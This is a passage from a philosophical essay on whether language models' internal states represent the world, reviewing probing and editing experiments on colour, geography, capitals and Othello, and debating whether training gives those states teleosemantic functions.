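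The rat faces a version of this problem too. If it has often run between neighbouring places, the connections among its place cells will match both its past runs and the layout. But the rat gets its food by following the paths, so the match with the layout better explains its success. It is much less obvious what should count as success for a language model.

The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models far weaker than those of 2026. Most showed that a correspondence exists, but only some tested whether the model uses it.

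### Colours

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) started with 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people. They placed the samples in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. They then gave the 18 most common colour terms to three models trained on text, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and recorded the activations.

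For each pair of terms, they measured how similar the activations were and how similar the colours were. They compared the two rankings of pairs with Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. When the terms appeared in sentences sampled from the web, BERT's best layer had a τ of 0.26. If we ignore ties, the rankings agreed on about 63% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. When they shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant.

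The correspondence is real but loose, and much simpler methods also produce it. Vectors made by counting which words occur near each colour term gave a τ of up to 0.17, and fastText, a word embedding method, gave 0.23. In a second test, the researchers trained a linear map from word vectors to colour coordinates and subtracted its score on scrambled colours. The count-based vectors scored 0.70 to 0.72, and BERT's best layer scored 0.76.

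Abdou and colleagues also found that colour terms in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well. We'd expect this if the activations follow how words are used, because these phrases are not mainly about how things look. The experiment doesn't answer either of Williams's questions, since the researchers didn't edit the activations or measure success at a task. It shows a correspondence, and word statistics could explain much of it.

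### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps and timelines in Llama-2 and Pythia, two families of models that other researchers had already trained. They ran the names of places, people, works and events through each model, recorded the activations, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from them. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in coordinates or dates that a probe accounts for on names it has not seen. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing the average every time scores about 0. The largest Llama-2 model had these scores:

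| Names | Number | What the probe predicts | R² |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

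A probe could score well even if the model has no map, only separate features for being in France, being in Japan and so on. The probe could learn where each country is from its own training data and place every town near the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. For each town, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions fell closer to the town's true location than its own predicted position did. Random guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out the town's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong spot. They call this weak evidence that the model has features for location itself. The result for historical figures was stronger, because leaving out a whole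 century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

Because probing alone doesn't show that a model uses the information a probe finds, Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single units that vary with place or date, and edited some of them. Such edits can show that the model is sensitive to those units, but it is causally sensitive to the map only if it is sensitive to the distances or directions between its states for different places.

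Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the clear organisation of these states goes "beyond mere statistical associations", but statistical associations can produce a map. In 2012, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Middle-earth is fictional, so a map derived from text can be orderly without corresponding to any real place.

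### Maps made from word counts

Since then, researchers have shown in much more detail how word statistics could produce these structures. Language models tend to arrange months in a ring and years along a curve, and linear probes can recover the coordinates of places. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) explains all three patterns by how often pairs of words occur together.

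They start with a measure of association between words i and j:

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the individual words. The score is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance. Word embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate these scores, as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

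A small example shows how a ring can result. Suppose the names of the four seasons have a score of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the seasons next to them, and 0.25 with the opposite season. If the dot products match these scores exactly, the squared distance between the vectors v and w for two seasons is

|v − w|² = v · v + w · w − 2 v · w

The squared distance is 1 + 1 − 2(0.5) = 1 between neighbouring seasons and 1 + 1 − 2(0.25) = 1.5 between opposite ones. The seasons therefore form a ring in the right order, although the method's only input was word counts.

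Karkada and colleagues found that real text has the regularity this example assumes. How strongly two months are associated depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and much the same holds for historical years. From this regularity they derived the shapes the vectors should form, and they found those shapes in simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, they calculated the pattern that would result if association depended only on distance, and it agreed well with both kinds of model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes a similar claim for hierarchies of concepts.

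These results considerably strengthen Williams's rival hypothesis. A ring of months or a map of states is no longer evidence that a model contains anything beyond word statistics. But one of their experiments shows that the simplest version of the hypothesis is wrong. They deleted all the statistics about months occurring with other months, then made new 1,000-dimensional embeddings from a 25,000-word vocabulary. The months still formed a ring in the correct order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings), and the embeddings even approximated the deleted statistics.

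They explain this by pointing out that many other words vary with the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The time of year affects so much of the vocabulary that deleting the links between months hardly disturbs the overall pattern. They could rebuild the ring from a few highly seasonal words, but not from number words such as "one" and "seventeen".

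The ring therefore reflects a pattern across the whole vocabulary, not just how often people mention two months together. That pattern exists largely because the seasons affect what people do and write about, so the ring's match with the calendar is no coincidence. A defender of the rival hypothesis can still say that the embeddings match the statistics of the whole vocabulary, and that this match is the only one the explanation needs. We can know where the ring came from without knowing which of its correspondences the model uses.

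A model can also apparently have the ring without using it to calculate. To find the month five months after November, a model could in principle move five steps around the ring. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### Finding capital cities by adding a vector

The word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), reported that subtracting the vector for "France" from that for "Paris" and adding that for "Italy" gives a result close to "Rome". The researchers did this arithmetic themselves. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked whether language models do something similar when they answer questions.

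In one experiment, researchers gave GPT2-Medium the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. They converted the activations at each layer into a prediction to see what the model would have output if it had stopped there. After layer 18, the top word was "Poland". In layer 19, one component added a vector to the activations, and the top word became "Warsaw".

Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and inserted it while the model was processing unrelated text. In one example, the text repeated "table mug free China" and stopped just before another "China", which the model would normally predict next. When they replaced the outputs of the corresponding components in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

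The method worked much less reliably when tested across all countries. The right capital typically rose from about tenth to third place in the model's ranking of possible next words, and reached the top in 21.3% of cases. Williams notes that the intervention had no real effect in about 37% of cases. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations between some less frequently mentioned countries and their capitals. They also found no sign of the mechanism for relations that are not one-to-one, or when the answer was already in the prompt.

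This experiment gives incomplete evidence of causal sensitivity. One saved vector can work for many countries only if the step from country to capital is similar for each, so a relation among the model's states helps explain its answers. But the later layers might respond only to where the activation ends up, without comparing the vectors for a country and its capital. Williams proposes that the model computes the step from France to Paris and then applies it to Poland. This goes beyond what the researchers tested, and he calls it somewhat speculative.

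The experiment doesn't address success relevance, because the words for countries and capitals also occur together in text. To test whether a model exploits the relation between countries and capitals or only the word statistics, Williams suggests adjusting its states to match one or the other more closely, then comparing the effects on performance. This test works only where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". If the model exploits the relation between countries and capitals, there should be a layer where moving its states towards Australia–Canberra improves performance more than moving them towards Australia–Sydney.

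### Pushing cities off the map

In the experiment closest to this test, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained a probe to predict the coordinates of cities from the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used the probe to edit the activations for each city in small steps, moving the predicted location either towards the city's true location or away from it. The model then had to complete a sentence saying which country the city was in.

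Moving the activations away from the true location reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Moving them closer raised it by only 0.18 percentage points. The researchers suggest the model was already close to the best it could do.

The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Edits that move an activation towards a target have a natural stopping point, but edits that move it away can continue until the activation is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Almost any model would then fail, whether or not it had been using a map. Improvements are better evidence because they are harder to produce by accident, but the improvement here was tiny.

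Chen and colleagues also ran a more specific test, using a separate classifier trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. They edited the activations for Tokyo towards the location of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil went up and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea went down, although not by enough to change its answer. This is more informative than a general drop in accuracy because the scores moved in the direction expected from the map. But the researchers trained the classifier themselves, so the test doesn't establish that the language model's own processing uses the map in this way.

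The study gives some support to both causal sensitivity and success relevance, but Williams raises two problems for success relevance. First, Chen and colleagues measured success by whether the country was correct, although GPT-Neo had been trained only to predict text. Second, they changed only the match with geography and never compared it with a match with word statistics. That comparison now seems essential, because Karkada and colleagues have shown how closely geography and word statistics can agree.

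### What happens when researchers flip a disc

Othello gives researchers more control, because they can calculate exactly which moves are legal on any board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The model's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for a model with random weights. The probe's low error rate also depended on the model's training, since the same kind of probe never got below about 25% error on a model with random weights.

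Editing the colour of a disc on the board can change which moves are legal. For example, if a black disc, a white disc and an empty square are next to each other in a row, in that order, Black may play in the empty square because this would trap the white disc between two black ones. If the white disc were changed to black, the move would be legal only if it trapped discs along another line.

Li and colleagues chose a single disc and adjusted the model's activations until the probe classified the disc as the other colour while the rest of the board stayed the same. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers could recover the original board from activations that the edit had not changed. So they repeated the edit at each later layer, and the model's predicted moves then changed to fit the edited board.

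Earlier work on a model trained to predict Othello moves needed non-linear probes to recover the board, because linear ones were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explain why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model classifies each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A direction that means "mine" therefore corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so no single direction could separate the colours. When they relabelled the discs this way, a linear probe worked, and they could control the model's moves by simple vector arithmetic.

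These experiments provide better evidence on causal sensitivity than on any of the other questions, at least for the states of individual squares. They also provide evidence of success relevance. After the edit, the model's states match the actual game less well, and the model predicts moves that may be illegal in that game. Its success at predicting legal moves therefore depends on how well its states match the board.

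However, they are mostly evidence for an informational account. The researchers changed whether a state carried the correct information about one square, but didn't test whether relations among the states mirror relations among the squares. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, come closer to testing structure. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that the models learn the layout of the board as well as how to play. The models learned very similar features of the board, and matched them to the real board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, but finding the layout in a model's states doesn't show that the model exploits it.

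### Coherent models and collections of shortcuts

A network might predict legal Othello moves by using one consistent model of the game or many narrow rules that usually give the right answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT as a compelling example of an internal model of something external. But a probe can recover the board state from either system, so researchers have developed other tests.

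Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a model has a coherent world model in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). If two sequences lead to the same situation, the model should allow the same continuations after both. In Othello, for instance, two orders of moves can produce the same board with the same player to move, so the same moves are legal. If two sequences lead to different situations, the model should allow different continuations.

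They applied these tests to models trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave valid next turns, and a probe could often recover the current intersection, but they did badly on the tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' outputs, it included streets that could not exist. The models also did badly with detours. In Othello, a model trained on random games did well on the tests, while one trained on championship games did not.

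*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reported a more specific problem. The researchers gave trained models small amounts of data on new tasks to see which distinctions the models would rely on. Othello models tended to treat different boards alike when the same next moves were legal on both. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted them well but didn't apply Newton's law of gravitation when adapted to predict forces.

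These findings undercut the claim that accurate prediction shows that a model has a coherent world model, but they do less to undercut the claim that it represents parts of the world. A tourist map with a few imaginary streets still represents the city, and it misleads people where it is wrong. The taxi models' failures on detours fit the idea that success depends on how well an internal map matches the streets, although a collection of memorised routes would also fail on detours.

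The Othello result is a bigger problem for structural accounts. If a model distinguishes boards only when their legal next moves differ, its states may correspond more closely to sets of legal moves than to boards. This is Williams's rival hypothesis applied to Othello, because the legal next moves are what the model had to predict. Li and colleagues' edits show that the model uses information about individual discs, so it can't be ignoring the board altogether. But it may compute parts of the board to work out the legal moves, without keeping a complete board for other uses.

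### What the structural route costs

Shea accepts exploited structural correspondences as well as exploited correlations, so a network that met both of Williams's conditions would satisfy this part of his theory without modification. Millikan's theory would need at most a small modification, since she already treats the bee dance as a system in which changes in the signal mirror changes in the location of nectar. Dretske's theory would need a medium modification, because it would have to recognise a second kind of relation besides indication. Place cells provide a good reason for that change independent of AI, since they are hard to explain fully if we consider only what each cell indicates.

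Relying on structural resemblance looks easier than extending a causal theory to cover information that comes entirely through people. Some of the difficulty remains, though, because words still have to connect the model's states to particular months or cities. The structural account doesn't remove the need for these connections, but it reduces what they must explain, since a few of them could fix the positions of many other states. If we know which points on a map are Paris, Rome and Madrid, the distances between them limit where the other cities can be.

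Success relevance also has the problem that Harding's tests had, because whether a correspondence contributes to success depends on the choice of task. The choice hardly matters for Australia, since people who write "the capital of Australia is" mostly follow it with the correct answer, "Canberra". It does matter in Williams's imaginary case, where Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw but few people know. A structural theory can't determine which correspondence the model should exploit there until something else settles the task, and Williams looks to the model's training to settle it.

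## Does training give internal states functions, as natural selection does?

Information and structure alone cannot determine when a network's state is wrong, because that also depends on what the state is supposed to do. In organisms, natural selection or learning determines this function. The second major modification would let machine training do the same for networks. Whether training is the right kind of process to do this is a separate question from what it favours.

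### Zebras, rats and a single weight

Some biologists think zebras have stripes because biting flies avoid landing on striped coats. If they are right, striped zebras once left more offspring than plain ones because their stripes deterred flies, and so the function of stripes is to deter flies.

Trial-and-error learning works in much the same way within one lifetime. A rat in a cage runs, jumps and pulls a lever, but only pulling the lever brings food. Because of the food, the rat comes to pull the lever more often than it runs or jumps. Garson (2016) points out in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that several selected-effects theorists, including Millikan and Papineau, accepted this kind of learning as a source of new functions in the 1980s.

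Gradient descent is harder to describe in these terms. Take the smallest possible network, which multiplies an input x by one weight w to make a prediction. Suppose w is 0.5, x is 2, and the correct answer, or target, is also 2. The prediction is 1. If the loss, or measure of error, is half the squared difference between prediction and target, then

L = ½(wx − 2)² = ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases:

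dL/dw = (wx − 2)x = (1 − 2) × 2 = −2

The algorithm multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight:

new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

The prediction is now 1.4 and the loss is 0.18.

The algorithm calculated which way to move the weight from 0.5 without trying other values, such as 0.3 or 0.6, so it did not select 0.7 over any alternative. A cruder program might have tried both 0.3 and 0.7, found losses of 0.98 and 0.18, and kept 0.7. The final weight would have been the same, but the program would have selected it over an alternative.

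Reinforcement learning is more like the rat's learning. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem four times, choosing its words partly at random, and a checking program gives the answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. One common method subtracts the average reward, which leaves scores of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. It then makes answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. Suppose these are the only possible answers and each starts at 25%. If the algorithm adds the scores to the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the rewarded answers rise to about 37% each and the others fall to about 13% each.

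This method still changes the weights by gradient descent, but the model now produces variant answers with different consequences. These answers also compete, since one can become more probable only if others become less so.

| Process | What varies | What lasts | Why it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Organisms in a population | Traits that leave more copies | Their effects on survival and reproduction |
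| Trial-and-error learning | Behaviours that one animal tries | Behaviours that bring a reward | The reward |
| Reinforcement learning on sampled answers | Answers from one model | Tendencies to give rewarded answers | Their higher rewards |
| Gradient descent on text | One set of weights over time | Changes that lower the loss | The lower loss |

A theory of content needs internal states to have functions, but reinforcement learning selects among answers. The rewarded answers came from different activations than the others, and the update makes those activations more likely too. Some of them may have contributed nothing to the reward, though, just as the heart's thumping contributed nothing to survival. Only the activations that helped produce the reward are candidates for having a function.

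### Does selection need rivals?

The variation in gradient descent might lie inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that acts on the network's random starting weights, strengthening patterns that reduce the error and weakening others. This is a fair description of early training, when some units happen to be slightly more useful than others. But selection in the strict sense chooses among variants that already exist, and gradient descent may later change a useful unit until it responds to something quite different.

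Another defence is that evolution and gradient descent share their mathematics. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) collects several results of this kind. In Russell Lande's equation from evolutionary genetics,

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

the average value z̄ of a trait moves up the gradient of the logarithm of average fitness W̄, at a rate that depends on the heritable variation G. Research from 2021 showed that randomly mutating a network's weights approximates gradient descent with added noise. In 2023, Kucharavy and colleagues showed that a class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent, in the limit, to stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, which uses a random sample of the data at each step.

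These results make it harder to treat evolution and gradient descent as completely different, but they don't show that gradient descent confers functions, because too many other processes share the same mathematics. *Direct From Darwin* also describes Frank's general law, which covers natural selection, gradient descent, Bayesian updating and Newton's method. Newton's method would take our weight from 0.5 straight to 1, its best value, by dividing the gradient by the curvature. That looks more like calculating an answer than selecting one. A ball rolling into a valley also follows a gradient, but its position doesn't have the function of being low.

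Garson gives three reasons why natural selection should count as a source of functions. It lets us distinguish functions from lucky accidents, explain why a trait exists by citing its effects, and say that a trait has a function it cannot perform. He concludes that any other process that lets us do these things should count too, so his own argument doesn't depend on resemblance to evolution.

There is a good case that gradient descent meets this standard, at least over many steps. At 0.7 our weight still makes the prediction too low, so the next step raises the weight to 0.82, and later steps move it towards 1. In a large network, training strengthens a weak feature because it slightly improves predictions. If the feature later stops improving them, it fails to do what explains why it is there. The ball has no comparable history, because nothing about it depends on how well it responded to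 anything.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection doesn't need a population. On his account, a single system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as recent ones did. He illustrates this with a single lock with 23 letter wheels, adapted from an example by Richard Dawkins and Neander. At one random combination per second, producing a particular phrase would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place, it should take about ten minutes, even if the letters must be found in order.

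Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, and they fit his second condition well. Our weight moved by 0.2, then by 0.12, and would stop moving at 1, so better values last longer. Neural networks fit the first condition less well, because each step goes in a direction that lowers the loss on the current data. The randomness comes mainly from the starting weights and the order of the data.

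If we used his conditions as a theory of function, which he does not, we would also have to attribute functions to things that have none. Suppose earthquakes occasionally jolt a boulder a short way across a hillside. It soon leaves steep ground and stays much longer in hollows, and neighbouring spots tend to be about equally steep. The boulder seems to meet all three conditions, but nothing has malfunctioned if it rolls out of a hollow.

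### Rocks, kittens and competing weights

Garson's theory has a similar problem with rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but resisting erosion isn't the function of their hardness. In 2016 he replied that functions arise only in populations, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that scattered rocks don't form a population. Critics then imagined rocks that do affect one another's chances, by smashing together in a rockfall or grinding together in a tumbler.

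In 2024, Garson narrowed his definition of a population. Its members must be of the same type, and each member's use of a common resource must affect the others' prospects by affecting their ability to use it. Two mice running for the same pellet of food meet this condition. Rocks in a tumbler wear one another down but use no common resource, so they don't form a population.

His main example of selection without reproduction is competition among synapses, the connections between neurons. If experimenters cover one of a newborn kitten's eyes for a few months, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. If they cover both eyes, the cells stay responsive to both. The synapses for the open eye must therefore be displacing the others, since disuse alone would also cause a loss when both eyes are covered.

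By contrast, Garson denies that Hebb's rule alone creates new functions. Under this rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron frequently activates another, whether or not the connection has competitors or does any good. Gradient descent does take account of whether strengthening a connection does any good, so Garson's denial may not extend to it, even though our weight had no competitor either.

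Weights in larger networks can affect one another in a way that resembles competition. Suppose a network takes two inputs, both equal to 2, multiplies each by its own weight and adds the results, and the target is again . If the first weight starts at 1 and the second at 0, the prediction is already perfect, so the second weight never grows, even though its input predicts the target equally well. The second weight would have grown if the first had also started at 0.

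Animals show a similar effect. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a noise, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned little about the light. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this with a rule in which learning depends on the gap between what an animal expects and what happens. Their rule has the same basic form as our gradient step.

A defender could therefore say that weights form a population and that the remaining error is the resource they share. This stretches Garson's definition, because a weight doesn't need error to last the way a mouse needs food to survive. The comparison is better when training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A connection then stays strong only if its effect on the loss keeps restoring it. Even so, gradient descent on text is a borderline case for Garson, whereas reinforcement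 learning fits his definition fairly well because answers compete for probability.

Millikan could avoid the issue by relying on derived functions, which a new item gets from the mechanism that produces it. Brandon Conley makes this reply to Garson about synapses, and Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses the wider objection that Millikan's theory can't give functions to new traits. For networks, the mechanism would be the training algorithm. Programmers keep copying certain algorithms because they produce networks with low error, so the algorithms have a selected effect, and the states they produce could derive functions from it. Garson finds this explanation needlessly roundabout for synapses. Its advantage for gradient descent is that weights don't need to compete, but it relies on programmers' choices, and the claim that people's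 purposes can supply functions needs its own defence.

### Is it learning, and does anything depend on it?

Shea's theory doesn't require rivals, because learning from feedback can stabilise an output by itself. Reinforcement learning clearly provides feedback. It is less clear that pre-training does, because the model's predictions don't affect the text it is trained on. But a child who checks her spelling against a printed list gets feedback, even though her answers don't change the list. In both cases, the learner keeps a way of responding because of how earlier responses turned out, which seems to be what Shea's theory requires.

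Dretske's account fits slightly less well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a state's function depends on conditioning having recruited it. In the peanut example, the animal already has a state that indicates the light, and learning gives that state control over reaching. Gradient descent usually shapes a state and its later uses together, so there may be no existing indicator to recruit. The account fits better when developers freeze a trained network and train a small classifier on its activations, because states that already carried information are then put to a new use.

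*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* raises the possibility that training is not genuine learning. Training differs from animal learning in ways that could support this doubt. A separate program changes the model's weights, the model does not act on anything during pre-training, and the weights normally stop changing before people use the model. But natural selection also changes organisms from outside, and it gives their parts functions without teaching the organisms anything. If learning and natural selection both confer functions because a thing's effects explain why it is there, another process that meets this condition should not be ruled out merely because it is neither learning nor natural selection.

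The objection that nothing is at stake for a network would be decisive if organisational theories were right, since they say that a part's function is what it does to help a self-maintaining system keep going. But on selected-effects theories, a function doesn't have to benefit the system that has it. Garson allows that learning could give the brain's reward system the function of pursuing cocaine at the expense of food and sex. He also suspects that stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome can acquire functions. Anyone who thinks functions require something to be at stake would have to deny them in these cases as well as in networks. Perhaps a system with nothing at stake has no interests, but it is hard to see why its states couldn't malfunction.

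### A language model from the swamp

If functions depend on history, two identical systems can differ in whether they have any. In Donald Davidson's original 1987 story, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates Swampman, a duplicate of a man. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two versions of the story for language models.

In the Swamp LLM thought experiment, developers train a model M₁ in the normal way. They also create an untrained model M₂ with random weights, which by extraordinary coincidence are identical to M₁'s. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that M₂'s states are not about anything in the world. Its weights carry no information, since nothing in the world shaped them, and its states have no functions, since nothing selected them. There is therefore no principled way to count some of its outputs as successes and others as failures.

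Their point about information applies only until someone uses the model. If a user tells M₂ that her sister lives in Lima, its activations then depend causally on what she wrote, and indirectly on where her sister lives. The only remaining reason to deny that those activations have content is that they lack a function.

In Lucky Pre-Training, M₂ goes through pre-training but not post-training, and its weights happen to be identical to those of the fully trained M₁. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that M₂'s states can have whatever content pre-training alone can establish. But any states that are about the world in M₁ because of preference tuning are not about the world in M₂.

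Papineau's general reply to Swampman cases, as the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* explains it, is that teleosemantics is a claim about the real nature of content, like the claim that water is H₂O. We can imagine a different chemical that behaves just like water, but that is no evidence that water isn't H₂O. The reply suits Swamp LLM well, because random weights would almost never match a trained model's. If a model had 100 billion weights and each could take only two values, the chance of matching them all would be one in 2 to the power of 100 billion.

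The historical view also allows M₂ to gain functions later. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even a brief period of fine-tuning would begin to establish them, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that Shea holds a similar view about Swampman. However, gradient descent mostly changes whatever is causing errors, so it would tend to leave a state that already works perfectly unchanged. The same is true of reinforcement learning. If all four sampled answers earn a reward of 1, each scores zero after we subtract the average, and no answer becomes more probable. Oddly, M₂'s faulty states would then acquire functions before its perfect ones.

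The best reply is that training also maintains the states it has produced. Updates on other examples often disturb a useful state slightly, and later updates restore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel in evolution, where selection can keep removing harmful mutations after a trait has spread to the whole population. A state that training has repeatedly restored exists partly because of what it does, even if it was perfect to begin with.

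### Copies that people actually make

Papineau's reply is no help with duplicates that really exist, and developers make unusual copies of models all the time.

An exact copy is the easiest case. When a company loads the same weights onto a thousand computers, each copy has those weights because the original did, so its states inherit their functions much as a zebra's stripes do. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar claim about models that combine an image encoder with a language model whose weights stay frozen, which is that if the language model's states were already about the world, they remain so in the combined system. Swamp LLM differs from an ordinary copy because its match with M₁ is a coincidence.

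Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely, for example by rounding 0.7134 to 0.7. The result is an imperfect copy, and imperfect copying preserves functions in biology too. Suppose a state used to distinguish singular from plural subjects, but after coarse rounding it often fails to. On the historical view, the state still has the function of carrying that information and now performs it badly, like the damaged pineal gland.

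In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" network to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student copies the teacher's behaviour but usually not its weights, and it may develop quite different internal states. These states get their functions from the student's own training, rather than simply inheriting them from the teacher's states. They lasted because they helped the student match the teacher, which leaves open whether they track the teacher's outputs or whatever those outputs track.

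It is harder to judge whether the internal states of a merged model have functions. In the simplest method of merging, developers fine-tune two copies of one model on different tasks and average their weights. If a weight is 0.7 in one copy and 0.9 in the other, it is 0.8 in the merged model, even though neither training run may have tested that value. States that both copies kept from the original model can keep their functions, and so can a state from just one copy if it survives the averaging well enough for us to trace it. Merging is a little like sexual reproduction, where an offspring's combination of genes is new but the genes come from lineages with a history of selection.

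Averaging might also produce a state that neither copy had. On the historical view, that state has no function at first, even if it is useful. It could gain one if developers made many merged models and kept this one because the state improved the model's answers. If they kept the model for some other reason, the state would still have no function.

Developers can also edit weights directly. Suppose they change a few of a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Training did not favour that association. But if training gave the surrounding mechanism the function of storing where landmarks are, the new state has a derived function, and it misrepresents where the tower is. If the developers instead built a new mechanism by hand, only their purposes could give it a function.

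### Does the history explain anything?

M₁ and Swamp LLM assign the same probabilities to the next token after every prompt. If researchers make the same edit to the activations in both, the effects are the same. A critic can fairly conclude that a model's history does not help explain what it does next.

But we also want to explain why a model succeeds. If M₁ reliably answers questions about capital cities, it does so because training favoured weights that produced good answers. Swamp LLM would answer them just as well, but only by luck.

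The quantised model is a stronger reason to consider history, because its history determines what counts as damage. If we looked only at what the model does now, we could describe how it differs from the original but would have no reason to call the difference a failure. An interpretability researcher who says that rounding has broken a state is implicitly relying on what the state was there to do.

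*Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers an alternative that does not depend on a system's actual history. Under this alternative, a system counts as optimised for some purpose if assuming that it is lets us predict many of its features. Swamp LLM's states could then have content, and so could the useful state that appeared when developers averaged two models. The drawback is that "1+1=2" would mean something even if drifting gas happened to form it. A defender could reply, as a commenter on the post suggests, that gas has no mechanisms that produce and use representations. This reply makes the alternative more plausible, but the alternative still has to explain what makes one way of using a state correct and another a malfunction.

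Lucky Pre-Training is the hardest verdict to defend. Grindrod objected to an earlier version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument on the grounds that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning could hardly make the difference between having content and lacking it. They reply that whether a model's states have content is a separate question from how impressive the model is, which is a good answer to an argument from capability. However, post-training often adjusts many weights that pre-training had already shaped, so both stages may contribute to a single state. There may then be no definite set of states that get their content from post-training, and if so, the verdict is less clear than Coelho Mollo and Millière make it sound.

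The history that the theory relies on is much easier to study in networks than in animals, because developers often save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. Researchers can check whether a state existed before post-training, and can repeat the training with different data or rewards to see whether the state still develops. Biologists can rarely do anything similar with a frog's ancestors.

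### Is counting training a principled change?

There are strong reasons, independent of AI, to think that learning in general can give internal states functions. Theorists counted trial and error and the selection of antibodies and synapses as sources of function in order to explain organisms. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, consider whether Garson's theory suits ecosystems and find that it avoids some of the older theory's difficulties. The reasons are weaker for gradient descent without competing variants, because Garson excludes Hebb's rule for lacking competition. A better precedent is the animal learning that Rescorla and Wagner described, in which a larger error produces a larger change.

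With this change, functions still explain why a state is there and how it can fail. The change also avoids giving functions to everything, provided that the theory requires a system to keep a way of responding because of how its earlier responses turned out. If following a gradient were enough, the rolling ball would have a function too. Our one-weight network meets the requirement and so has a function, but representation also requires information and use.

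The modified theory can also turn out to be wrong about particular networks. If a state's function is to help a model predict text, it should develop less often when developers remove the examples on which it helps from the training data. If two features would be equally useful, a model that has learned one should develop the other more slowly. If a state developed just as readily when it made no difference to the loss, training would not have kept it for its effects, so on this theory it would have no function.

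Shea's theory would need a small change to count reinforcement learning as a source of functions, and another small change to count pre-training, if comparison with existing text is a kind of feedback. Dretske's would need a small change for reinforcement learning and a medium one for states that form together with their uses. Garson can add reinforcement learning as a new instance of his condition, but including ordinary gradient descent would be a medium change because he would have to widen his idea of a population. Neander's 1991 definition would need at least a medium change to include either kind of training.

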